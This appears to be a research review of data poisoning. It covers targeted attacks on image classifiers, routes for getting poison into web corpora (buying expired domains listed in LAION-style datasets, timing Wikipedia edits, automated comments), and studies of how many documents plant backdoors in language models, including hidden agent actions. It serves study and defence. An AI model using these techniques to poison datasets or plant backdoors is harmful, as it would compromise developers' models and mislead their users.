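| Attack | Six-layer network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 52.50% | 1.25% |
| Bullseye polytope | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| MetaPoison | 35.00% | 42.50% |
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90.00% |

The attacker could change each pixel by up to 32 out of 255 for the six-layer network but only 16 for ResNet-18, so the columns differ in more than network depth. Gradient matching succeeded 80% of the time against ResNet-18 on ImageNet, with a poisoning rate of 0.05% and pixel changes of at most 8. Preparing the poison took less than four hours on one processor. The method did less well against Cloud AutoML, where the attacker's label was the top prediction in one run out of five at a poisoning rate of 0.1% and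 with pixel changes of up to 32.

Randomly cropping and flipping images during training, as many developers do, can also disrupt the poison. In one CIFAR-10 test, this cut the success rate of gradient matching from 100% to 32.5%. When the attacker applied the same random changes while preparing the poison, the success rate rose back to 91%.

### Knowledge of the victim and choice of target

Poison succeeds much less often when the attacker guesses the wrong architecture. One common benchmark tested attacks under uniform conditions, which lowered many reported success rates. On it, poison prepared on ResNet-18 using *Witches' Brew* succeeded 45% of the time against ResNet-18 but only 8% of the time against VGG11, an older architecture. Preparing the poison on six networks of three architectures, including VGG11, raised success against VGG11 to 35%. Access to similar training data also matters.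 Aghakhani and colleagues found that success fell to 20–25% when their surrogate models shared no training images with the victim's feature extractor, even though only the last layer of the victim's model was trained on the poisoned data.

An attack's success rate depends heavily on its target. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used gradient matching to try to make a model misclassify each of 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes as each of the nine other classes, with eight training runs per attempt. The average success rate was 79%, but few attempts were close to it. About 59% worked in every run, and 17% worked in fewer than 40% of runs.

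To predict which targets would be hard to attack, they trained 100 networks on clean data and recorded how often each test image was classified correctly throughout training. The attack succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 planes with the highest scores and 94% of the time on the 50 with the lowest. Confidence at the end of training was a poor predictor, because images that the finished model classified correctly with near certainty were still easy to attack if it had sometimes misclassified them earlier.

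The score made less difference at higher poisoning rates. For dogs, which are easy targets, attacks at a poisoning rate of 0.1% succeeded 26% of the time on high-scoring images and 66% of the time on low-scoring ones, but at 1% they succeeded at least 96% of the time on both. The score also did not predict success on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes and only 500 training images in each, probably because the networks hadn't learned those classes well.

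Xu and colleagues conclude that researchers should test attacks on the hardest targets, because average results exaggerate how well attacks work on them. That makes sense if the attacker needs one particular input misclassified. An attacker who can pick any image will do better than the average, but some of those successes mean little, because the clean model already predicted the class the attacker wanted in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and wanted class.

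These experiments used ResNet-18 and VGG networks. The attacks have changed little, and *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to clean poisoned data, still treats feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching as the three representative clean-label targeted attacks. Much of the recent work on newer architectures concerns clean-label backdoors instead. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports success rates of 85% on ConvNeXt-S, a modern convolutional network, and 79% on Swin-T, an image transformer, after the victim had fine-tuned every layer. *CBV* (2026) extends clean-label backdoors to models that take both images and text, in a setting where the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture. According to *HalluProbe* (2026), such backdoors are generally weaker than those that use wrong labels, but harder to detect.

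### Poisoning a whole group

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced subpopulation poisoning. The attack needs no trigger and no access to the victim's parameters or exact training data. Unlike the attacks above, its main version uses wrong labels.

The attacker can choose the group by known attributes, such as age and sex, or let an algorithm find one. For the second method, Jagielski and colleagues trained a surrogate network on similar data and used its features to divide the examples into 100 clusters. They then took examples from the chosen cluster, gave them all the same wrong label and added them to the training set. Clusters based on the network's last layer were easier to attack than clusters based on raw pixels. On CIFAR-10, error in the five most affected clusters rose by 33 percentage points with last-layer clusters and 19 with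 pixel clusters.

Larger networks were usually more vulnerable. When a pretrained VGG-16 network was fine-tuned on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, 126 poisoned images raised its error in one cluster by 74 percentage points. Across the five worst-affected clusters, error rose by an average of 62 points inside the cluster and 1.3 points outside it. The attack also worked on film reviews classified by BERT, a language model. When poisoned reviews outnumbered the cluster's own by two to one, error rose by 51 points in the worst-affected cluster and by less than one point elsewhere.

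Most of this damage doesn't show up in overall accuracy. If a cluster makes up 1% of inputs, a 62-point rise in its error lowers overall accuracy by only 0.6 points. Damage outside the cluster brings the total drop to about 1.9 points, which might take a model from 86.3% to 84.4%. A developer could notice this drop by comparing the model with a clean one, but would otherwise have little reason to suspect an attack. The attack can also harm a protected group. In a test on census data, accuracy in predicting the incomes of Black women who had finished high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%.

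*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that groups in the same census data varied widely in vulnerability, even to stronger attacks that altered features as well as labels. An attacker with a fixed list of targets can also do better when the targets come from one cluster. When Jagielski and colleagues used gradient matching against 30 images at once, it changed the predictions for 13% of them if they came from one cluster and 7% if they were random images from one class.

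Jagielski and colleagues proved that no purely algorithmic defence can rule out these attacks for learners that decide each group's labels separately. With $n$ training examples and $k$ groups, an attacker needs at most $n/k$ poisoned examples to change the result for some group, because they can outnumber its clean examples. Real networks don't fit this description exactly, and none of the groups in the experiments fell to zero accuracy. A carefully annotated validation set could expose the damage, but the developer would have to know which groups to check.

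## How poisoned content gets into web-scale datasets

The attacks described so far begin with poison already in the training set. When a developer trains on web data, an outsider first has to get the poison there. Publishing it is easy because, as *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) notes, anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, post on Reddit or put a billion tokens of text on their own website. It is harder to ensure that the text is still online when someone collects the data and that it gets through the cleaning that follows.

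### From web page to training corpus

Most open text corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages collected roughly once a month. Corpus builders extract the main text from each page's code and keep pages in the languages they want. They remove duplicates and discard pages that break simple rules about length, repetition or symbols. Many then score the remaining pages with a small classifier trained to recognise good text.

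These steps remove most of the crawl. For *CuraWeb* (2026), a corpus built from twelve years of Common Crawl, deleting exact copies cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and a blacklist of spam and adult sites reduced that to 39.1 billion, all before any selection for quality. Removing duplicates can even help an attacker. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open language model, kept the most recently crawled document from each cluster of duplicates. If a page gains a poisoned comment between two crawls but otherwise stays the same, this rule could keep the poisoned version.

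| Stage | What happens | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | A page goes online | Run a site, edit a wiki or post a comment |
| Crawl or snapshot | A program saves a copy | Make sure the poison is on the page at that moment |
| Text extraction | Software keeps the main text and drops menus | Choose where on the page the poison appears |
| Filtering and deduplication | Rules and classifiers discard most pages | Write poison that resembles ordinary text |
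| Download | Developers fetch the finished dataset | Take over a web address, if the dataset lists addresses instead of content |

### Buying addresses that a dataset still lists

Large image datasets are often published as lists of web addresses, without the images. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes a collection of 5.85 billion image-caption pairs, in which each entry gives the image's web address, caption and dimensions, and a score for how well the image and caption match. Publishing only the addresses saves storage and avoids some copyright and privacy problems. But anyone training on the images has to download them from the original sites, perhaps years later.

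*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could exploit this delay through split-view poisoning, so called because the dataset's makers and its later users see different content at the same address. Owners lose their domain names if they stop paying for them, and whoever buys a lapsed domain can serve any image at every address the dataset lists there. The buyer can't change the captions, which are part of the published list, but can look for domains whose images have useful captions.

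Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets and counted those that had expired. They then checked which of these were for sale and calculated how many images an attacker could control for $1,000 by first buying the domains with the most images per dollar.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
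| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |

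At 2023 prices, an attacker could have spent $60 on expired domains and controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000) for a year. Older datasets are generally more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, a buyer could already have taken over more than 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

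The attack affects only people who download the images after the attacker buys the domains. To find out whether people were still downloading them, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains from each dataset and logged the requests they received, without serving any images. They counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the listed images on those domains and sent few unrelated requests. They recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. CC-3M, by then four years old, still had at least 29 downloads a month.

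"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" tested this kind of attack on a private copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten unrelated pictures, the researchers chose 1,000 entries whose captions mentioned a particular object, such as an apple, and replaced the images in those entries with the picture. They used only entries whose images were hosted on domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. A model trained on the altered dataset to match images with captions then labelled six of the ten pictures as the chosen object, although the poisoned entries for each picture made up only 0.00025% of the dataset.

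Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the attack. In CC-3M, one domain had both changed owners and begun to serve different images, but the new owner was only showing adverts. Their search of LAION-400M was less thorough because they checked only a sample of the millions of domains with altered images.

Six of the ten datasets have since added cryptographic hashes, which let a downloader reject any image that has changed, and the most popular download tool can now check them. LAION, the non-profit behind several of these datasets, withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 after a Stanford researcher found links to suspected child sexual abuse images. It later reissued the dataset without the known links as Re-LAION-5B. LAION (2024) says that the hashes it computed in 2023, in response to Carlini and colleagues, also keep swapped images out of the new version, but this works only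 if downloaders check the hashes.

Carlini and colleagues list three large datasets that other makers released without hashes after the team first published its results. DataComp CommonPool, which its makers intended as a follow-up to LAION-5B, also consists of web addresses instead of images, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025).

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

A malicious edit to Wikipedia can end up in a training set even though other editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site, so dataset makers download the snapshots it offers of all its articles. If a malicious edit is live when the snapshot program copies the page, the edit stays in that snapshot even if someone reverts it a minute later. Carlini and colleagues called this frontrunning poisoning.

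Timing the edit was feasible because the snapshots followed a fixed routine. In 2022, the English Wikipedia's snapshots began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs each worked through a block of articles in order, at much the same speed every time. An attacker could therefore predict when a program would reach article $i$ from the previous snapshot:

$$\hat{t}_i = t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

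Here $t_0$ is the start of the new snapshot, which Wikipedia announces, and the bracket is the time the program took to reach the article last time. If it took 9 hours and 20 minutes and the new snapshot starts at midnight, the attacker should expect the program to copy the article at about 9:20 a.m. Wikipedia doesn't publish when it copies each article, but Carlini and colleagues could narrow it down by checking which edits to neighbouring articles were in the snapshot. They estimated that an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour of the copy.

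They then studied 18 months of past edits and found that about 32% of reversions had taken more than an hour. An attacker who edits too early gives other editors time to undo the change, while one who edits too late misses the snapshot. If the attacker edits at $\hat{t}_i + a$, the share of edits that get in is

$$A(a) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} \big(1 - p_{\text{rev}}(i, a)\big)\, \mathbb{1}[\text{edit } i \text{ is in time}]$$

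where $D$ is the set of articles, $p_{\text{rev}}(i, a)$ is the chance that someone reverts the edit before the snapshot, and the last factor is 1 if the edit is in time and 0 if not. The best choice of $a$ gave 6.5%.

That calculation uses timing assumptions that are unfavourable to the attacker. An edit counts as late if it comes after the earliest moment at which the program could have copied the article, and editors have until the latest possible moment to revert it. The calculation also allows only one attempt per article. But it leaves out bans and limits on how fast one person can edit, which would stop anyone from changing 6.5% of Wikipedia. The figure is more useful as the average chance that a single well-timed edit gets into the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues used only records of past edits because they considered it unethical to vandalise pages as a test.

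Of 35 Wikipedias in other languages, 22 were more exposed than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, so the timing of the copying is easier to predict. Multilingual training sets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do.

The snapshot routine has changed since then. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) records a January 2026 decision to end the mid-month snapshots, which leaves an attacker one opportunity a month instead of two. Its *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025) describes new exports that the foundation now generates from a stored table of page revisions, and the 2022 timing method may not work on these. But the foundation has no plans to remove the older system's file of current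 articles, so the original weakness may persist there.

### Posting comments across the web

Although developers often give Wikipedia extra weight in training, it makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked whether an attacker could reach the rest of the web by posting comments automatically on other people's sites. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the inclusion probability, the chance that text placed on the web ends up in a finished training corpus, as a product of three stages:

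$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured})$$

For the first stage, researchers searched 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4%. For the second, they took saved copies of pages with comments, replaced the comments with question-and-answer texts averaging 37.5 words, and ran the software that extracts the main text. The software kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

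The third stage applied the filters used for Dolma 3. Rules about length, repetition and similar features passed 28.8% of the pages, language checks passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what remained. Together, these filters let through 5.5%. The inclusion probability is therefore

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13%. In experiments, about 250 poisoned documents have been enough to plant a backdoor. To get that many into the corpus, an attacker would have to try 250/0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages.

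Most of those attempts would fail at once because the page has no comments. An attacker who skipped such pages would need to post only about 6,300 comments (250 divided by the product of the last two probabilities). The 3.4% is probably too high, though, because it includes pages where strangers can't comment. In a larger count by Graf and colleagues, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment systems (23%) accepted posts without an account. If the attacker could use only such pages, and comments there survived at the same rate, the attacker would have to try more than 800,000 pages.

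Pages with planted comments passed the filters 5.5% of the time, not much less than the 7.2% for pages with their original comments. Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite failed comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but survival did not rise significantly. The filters assess whole documents, and a comment is usually a small part of one, so whether a page passes may depend mainly on its other text.

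Adverts also let outsiders place text on other people's pages, but they fail as a route into training data. Most adverts load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl saves the page without running them. Of more than a million advert slots in its archive, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advert. Graf and colleagues then reloaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most adverts now appeared, but in separate frames that the text extractor couldn't read. The little advert text it could read was automatic topic suggestions and stray code, which advertisers don't control. The study left out adverts that site owners sell and place themselves.

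Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues paraphrased poisoned pages in this way and checked what was left:

| Kind of poison | What had to survive | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that one company or product is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The answer | 70.0% |
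| Harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repetition of the prompt after a trigger | The exact repetition | 1.0% |

Rewriting works well against backdoors that need an exact string, but much less well against propaganda, whose meaning can survive a change of wording.

Graf and colleagues simulated all the injections to avoid harming real sites. They did post comments on their own test site, which ran the common blogging software WordPress and allowed anonymous comments, and confirmed that the text reached the extractor's output. But they didn't measure how many comments spam filters and moderators would block or delete before a crawler arrived. The estimate also depends on one set of filters and on Common Crawl, which may differ from what commercial developers collect. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report*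 (2026) describes web data that combines crawls from third-party providers with a selected part of Common Crawl.

### Planted text in real crawls

Some website owners already deliberately serve misleading text to AI crawlers. "Tarpits" waste a crawler's time by trapping it in an endless maze of generated pages, and a service called Poison Fountain supplies text and code with deliberate errors. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined eight sites that Reddit users had identified as serving such material. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents of this material from three of the sites, all run by the tools' own developers.

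One tarpit page had also reached FineWeb, a public training corpus built from Common Crawl. Zhang and colleagues found it by searching the parts of FineWeb that came from two earlier crawls, which had captured 36 pages of the maze. One in 36 is close to the 3.0% of the maze's archived pages that their reconstruction of FineWeb's filters kept. The match shows that planted text can get through a real pipeline and that such simulations can predict roughly how often.

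The share of text that survived filtering varied greatly between pipelines, so the 5.5% that Graf and colleagues measured may not apply elsewhere. Filters modelled on three public corpora kept 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of Poison Fountain's text. Layout and punctuation often mattered more than content. In one test, FineWeb's filters kept 91.9% of computer-generated nonsense pages, but only 16.4% after the researchers removed the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs.

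A public filtering pipeline for source code kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, although human reviewers found errors in about two thirds of the Poison Fountain samples they checked. The pipeline takes its data from public code repositories, so someone would have to upload the faulty code to one before the pipeline could collect it.

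## How many poisoned documents a language model needs

Until 2025, researchers who studied pretraining poisoning usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, for example, used 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models look safer because they train on more text, so the attacker needs more poisoned documents. At 1,680 tokens per document, 0.1% of the corpus is about 7,000 documents for a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion training tokens, and about 155,000 documents for a model with 13 billion parameters.

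Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the model and its training corpus.

### The pretraining experiment

The team pretrained 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters and trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The two smaller sizes also trained on half and twice that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and training length. The team trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each number.

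The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Researchers can measure this behaviour during pretraining, whereas they can measure a backdoor that switches off a model's refusals only after the model has learned to refuse.

To measure success, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 held-out passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed. With 250, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every size. As a share of the training data, that is very little:

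$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

$$\frac{420{,}000}{12 \text{ billion}} = 0.0035\% \qquad\qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260 \text{ billion}} = 0.00016\%$$

The first percentage is for the 600-million-parameter model and the second is for the 13-billion-parameter model, which learned the backdoor even though it trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

With 250 documents, the smallest model finished with a perplexity increase of about 240, and the other three with increases of roughly 400 to 520, according to graphs published by Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. With 500 documents, all four sizes finished between about 355 and 460. The backdoor generally appeared after a model had seen between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, so 250 is probably not far above the minimum for this behaviour.

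### Density, order and later clean training

Full pretraining runs are expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran further tests by resuming the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published intermediate checkpoints. In these tests, the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They varied the poison's share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on. The amount of clean text in its earlier training made little difference. With the same learning rate, four fully poisoned batches were enough for a high success rate whether training resumed from the checkpoint at 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches.

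Souly and colleagues found that when poisoned examples made up a larger share of each batch, it took more of them to reach the same success rate. A model updates its parameters once per batch, and these batches held 1,024 examples. So 500 poisoned examples last for about one update if they fill half of each batch, and about five if they fill a tenth. The researchers suggest that a model has to take a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data, however many poisoned examples each step includes. In a real corpus, poisoned documents would be so rare that most would be the only one in their batch, and the number of poisoned documents would roughly equal the number of steps on poisoned data.

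That hypothesis doesn't explain why the clean steps in between don't remove the backdoor. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the extra clean data. But this can't be the whole explanation, because halving or doubling the corpus also made little difference when the model's size stayed the same. Clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so training on it probably does little to change how the model responds to the trigger.

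Training on clean data eventually weakens the backdoor. After Souly and colleagues stopped adding poisoned data to the Pythia runs, the attack's success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 more steps. How quickly it fell depended on how they had arranged the poisoned data, but they had too few cases to say which arrangement makes the backdoor last longest.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They then used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5-Turbo the language switch. The attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.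 Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

For GPT-3.5-Turbo, they fitted a formula to the attack success rate (ASR), with $k$ as the poison count and $n$ as the size of the dataset:

$$\text{ASR} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{k}}$$

By this formula, increasing $n$ from 1,000 to 100,000 adds only about five examples to the $k$ needed for any given success rate, which is what "near-constant" means here. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas might fit almost as well, so it isn't safe to extend this one to much larger datasets.

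The constant also depends on the training settings. Lowering the learning rate for GPT-3.5-Turbo to a sixteenth of its highest value raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. An attacker who doesn't know the developer's settings would therefore want to include extra poisoned examples.

### When clean data helps the attacker

Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German on 72% of test prompts that contained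 the name and on none that didn't. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps had no such effect.

Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine the name with the number task, so training can attach the tendency to the task instead. Clean lists show the same task without the tendency, which leaves the name as the best predictor. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model, where $L$ is the fraction of the trait that the trigger brings out:

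$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that closely matches the poison. The constants $a$ and $c$ reflect how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples give $L = 0.03$ without clean data and $L = 0.76$ with 100,000 matching clean examples. Matching clean data therefore helps the attacker, but the number of poisoned examples limits how high $L$ can go. With 100 poisoned examples, $L$ can't rise above 0.06, however much clean data there is.

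Most of a web corpus, unlike the clean data in this setting, is unrelated to the poison. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. Adding clean data also began to weaken the backdoor once batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example, as they normally do in pretraining. The team tested only small models and describes the formula as a simplified hypothesis.

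Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a different theory relating the poisoning rate $\pi$ to the trigger strength needed, $\alpha$. They solved the case of a single artificial neuron trained on bell-shaped clusters of data. As the poisoning rate falls, $\alpha$ must grow as $\pi^{-1/2}$ if the neuron can't learn new features, but only as $\pi^{-1/4}$ if it can, because it then develops a detector for the trigger. If the corpus grows twentyfold while the number of poisoned documents stays the same, the trigger must be about 4.5 times stronger in the first case and 2.1 times stronger in the second. In this theory, feature learning makes dilution much less of an obstacle but doesn't remove it.

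Some attacks still depend on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. In a fine-tuning test in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. Both mixes were 40% poisoned. The attack aimed to change a model's general attitude to a subject, without a trigger. In such an attack, clean examples probably influence the same answers as the poisoned ones, much as correct labels offset false ones when a model predicts a single average.

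### Harder behaviours and larger models

Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours in models with at most 13 billion parameters, and did not show that a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training. Their study still appears to be the largest published pretraining test of whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their percentage of the training data. Later experiments have mostly tested other behaviours in small models, and the number of poisoned examples needed has varied widely.

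*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) fine-tuned Llama and GPT models to reply to requests containing a trigger with a single word of agreement. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a software agent to add a hidden action to the one its user requested. They did 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model and varied the poisoned and clean data separately. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a harmful action in an agent during pretraining and measured it after a full course of clean post-training.

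| Behaviour after the trigger | Stage of poisoning | Poison count and result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-word agreement | Fine-tuning | Near 100% success between 20 and 50 | *The 'Sure' Trap* |
| Switch to German | Fine-tuning | Over 80% success between 50 and 90 | Souly and colleagues |
| Gibberish | Pretraining | 100 failed, 250 worked | Souly and colleagues |
| Hidden extra action | Fine-tuning | None worked below 750, success common from about 1,000 | Pallakonda and colleagues |
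| Harmful agent action | Pretraining | 250 gave 0%, 2,500 at most 1.4% | Hu and colleagues |

Pallakonda and colleagues confirm that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Models never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up almost half of the data. Near that threshold, the outcome depended largely on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Clean data also helped keep the backdoor hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, 20 of 27 backdoored models performed the hidden action on more than 2% of prompts without the trigger, compared with 5 of 36 otherwise.

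The results of Hu and colleagues are the clearest evidence against treating 250 as a general figure. The researchers counted a prompt as a success if the action appeared in any of 32 attempts. Even by this lenient measure, 250 documents produced no successes in models with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. With 50,000 documents and a rare trigger, the success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, from the smallest model to the largest. Each figure comes from one training run, so the differences between sizes may be noise. The rates were also measured after post-training, so a low rate could mean that the model didn't learn the behaviour well, that post-training removed it, or both.

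The trigger's complexity also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) describes tests with triggers ranging from a single token to increasingly complicated rules. In the most complicated setting, most runs failed to learn the rule from 10,000 examples. Backdoor success doesn't follow a simple trend with model size either. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports backdoor experiments on models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors worked well at 70 billion, while one that changed the sentiment of answers worked in several smaller models but failed at 7 billion and 70 billion. Those experiments didn't compare the number of poisoned documents with their percentage of the training data, so they neither confirm nor refute the constant-count result at larger scale.

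Anthropic argues that the attacker's main difficulty has always been getting poisoned documents into the corpus, since writing 250 of them is trivial. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make that page longer. This might work only if the training software spreads the page's text over enough separate updates. The count still matters to an attacker who posts comments across the web, as in the study by Graf and colleagues, because ten times as many documents take ten times as many attempts.

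### Teaching a response that never appears in the corpus

The pretraining attacks above put the response the attacker wants, or a description of it, in the training data, where a filter could look for it. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can learn a response that appears nowhere in its training data. The method, called indirect data poisoning, applies the gradient matching of *Witches' Brew* to text.

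The attacker chooses a secret prompt, unlike ordinary text, and a secret response of random tokens. The attacker then searches for a different text whose gradient matches the gradient from training a model to give this response to this prompt.

Tokens can't be changed by tiny amounts the way an image's pixels can, so Bouaziz and colleagues gave each position in the text a probability for every token in the vocabulary. They adjusted these probabilities by following the gradient, then drew the final tokens from them.

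They tested the method on models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They prepared the poison using one trained model, then trained another from scratch, with a different random start and the poison scattered through its data. Poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens was enough to teach the new model a secret, and its scores on standard benchmarks didn't fall noticeably. The attacker needed to know the victim model's architecture and its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Putting the secret directly into the corpus worked better, but a developer can counter that by blocking the model from repeating its training text word for word.

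Bouaziz and colleagues designed the method for dataset owners who want to find out whether someone has trained on their data. The owner hides the poison in the dataset, later gives a suspect model the secret prompt, and checks whether each token of the secret response is among the model's $\ell$ most likely predictions. If the model never saw the dataset, the chance of a match is $\ell/V$ per token, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. With $\ell = 20$ and $V = 49{,}136$, that is about 0.04%, and the chance of two or more matches in 20 tokens is about 3 in 100,000. In their strongest reported result, the probability of a false positive was below $10^{-55}$.

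The owner can run this test using only the model's list of likely next tokens, which some commercial services provide, without access to its parameters. An attacker could try the same technique with a harmful response, and a search of the corpus for that response would find nothing. However, the secrets in these experiments were random strings, which are much simpler than a behaviour that has to adapt to each new request.

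## Whether pretraining poison survives later training

Most people use a language model only after post-training. An attacker who can only plant text on the web cannot influence that stage, and developers usually choose its data more carefully. Pretraining poison is therefore a threat mainly if its effects survive clean post-training. The experiments that used 250 documents to plant a backdoor measured it before any post-training.

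### Why clean training might leave a backdoor in place

A very simple model shows how a backdoor could survive and how it could disappear. Suppose a language model performs the attacker's behaviour with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bt)}}$$

where $t$ is 1 if the trigger is in the input and 0 if it isn't. The number $a$ is the general tendency towards the behaviour, and $b$ is what the trigger adds. If poisoned pretraining leaves $a = -4$ and $b = 7$, the behaviour appears 2% of the time without the trigger and 95% of the time with it.

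Each training example changes $b$ in proportion to $(p - y)\,t$, where $y$ is 1 if the example shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Clean data don't contain the trigger, so $t = 0$ and $b$ stays at 7 however long the training lasts. But clean data can change $a$. If post-training discourages the behaviour in general and $a$ falls to −9, the trigger works only 12% of the time. The backdoor then looks almost removed, but $b$ hasn't changed, and anything that raised $a$ again would make the trigger work more often.

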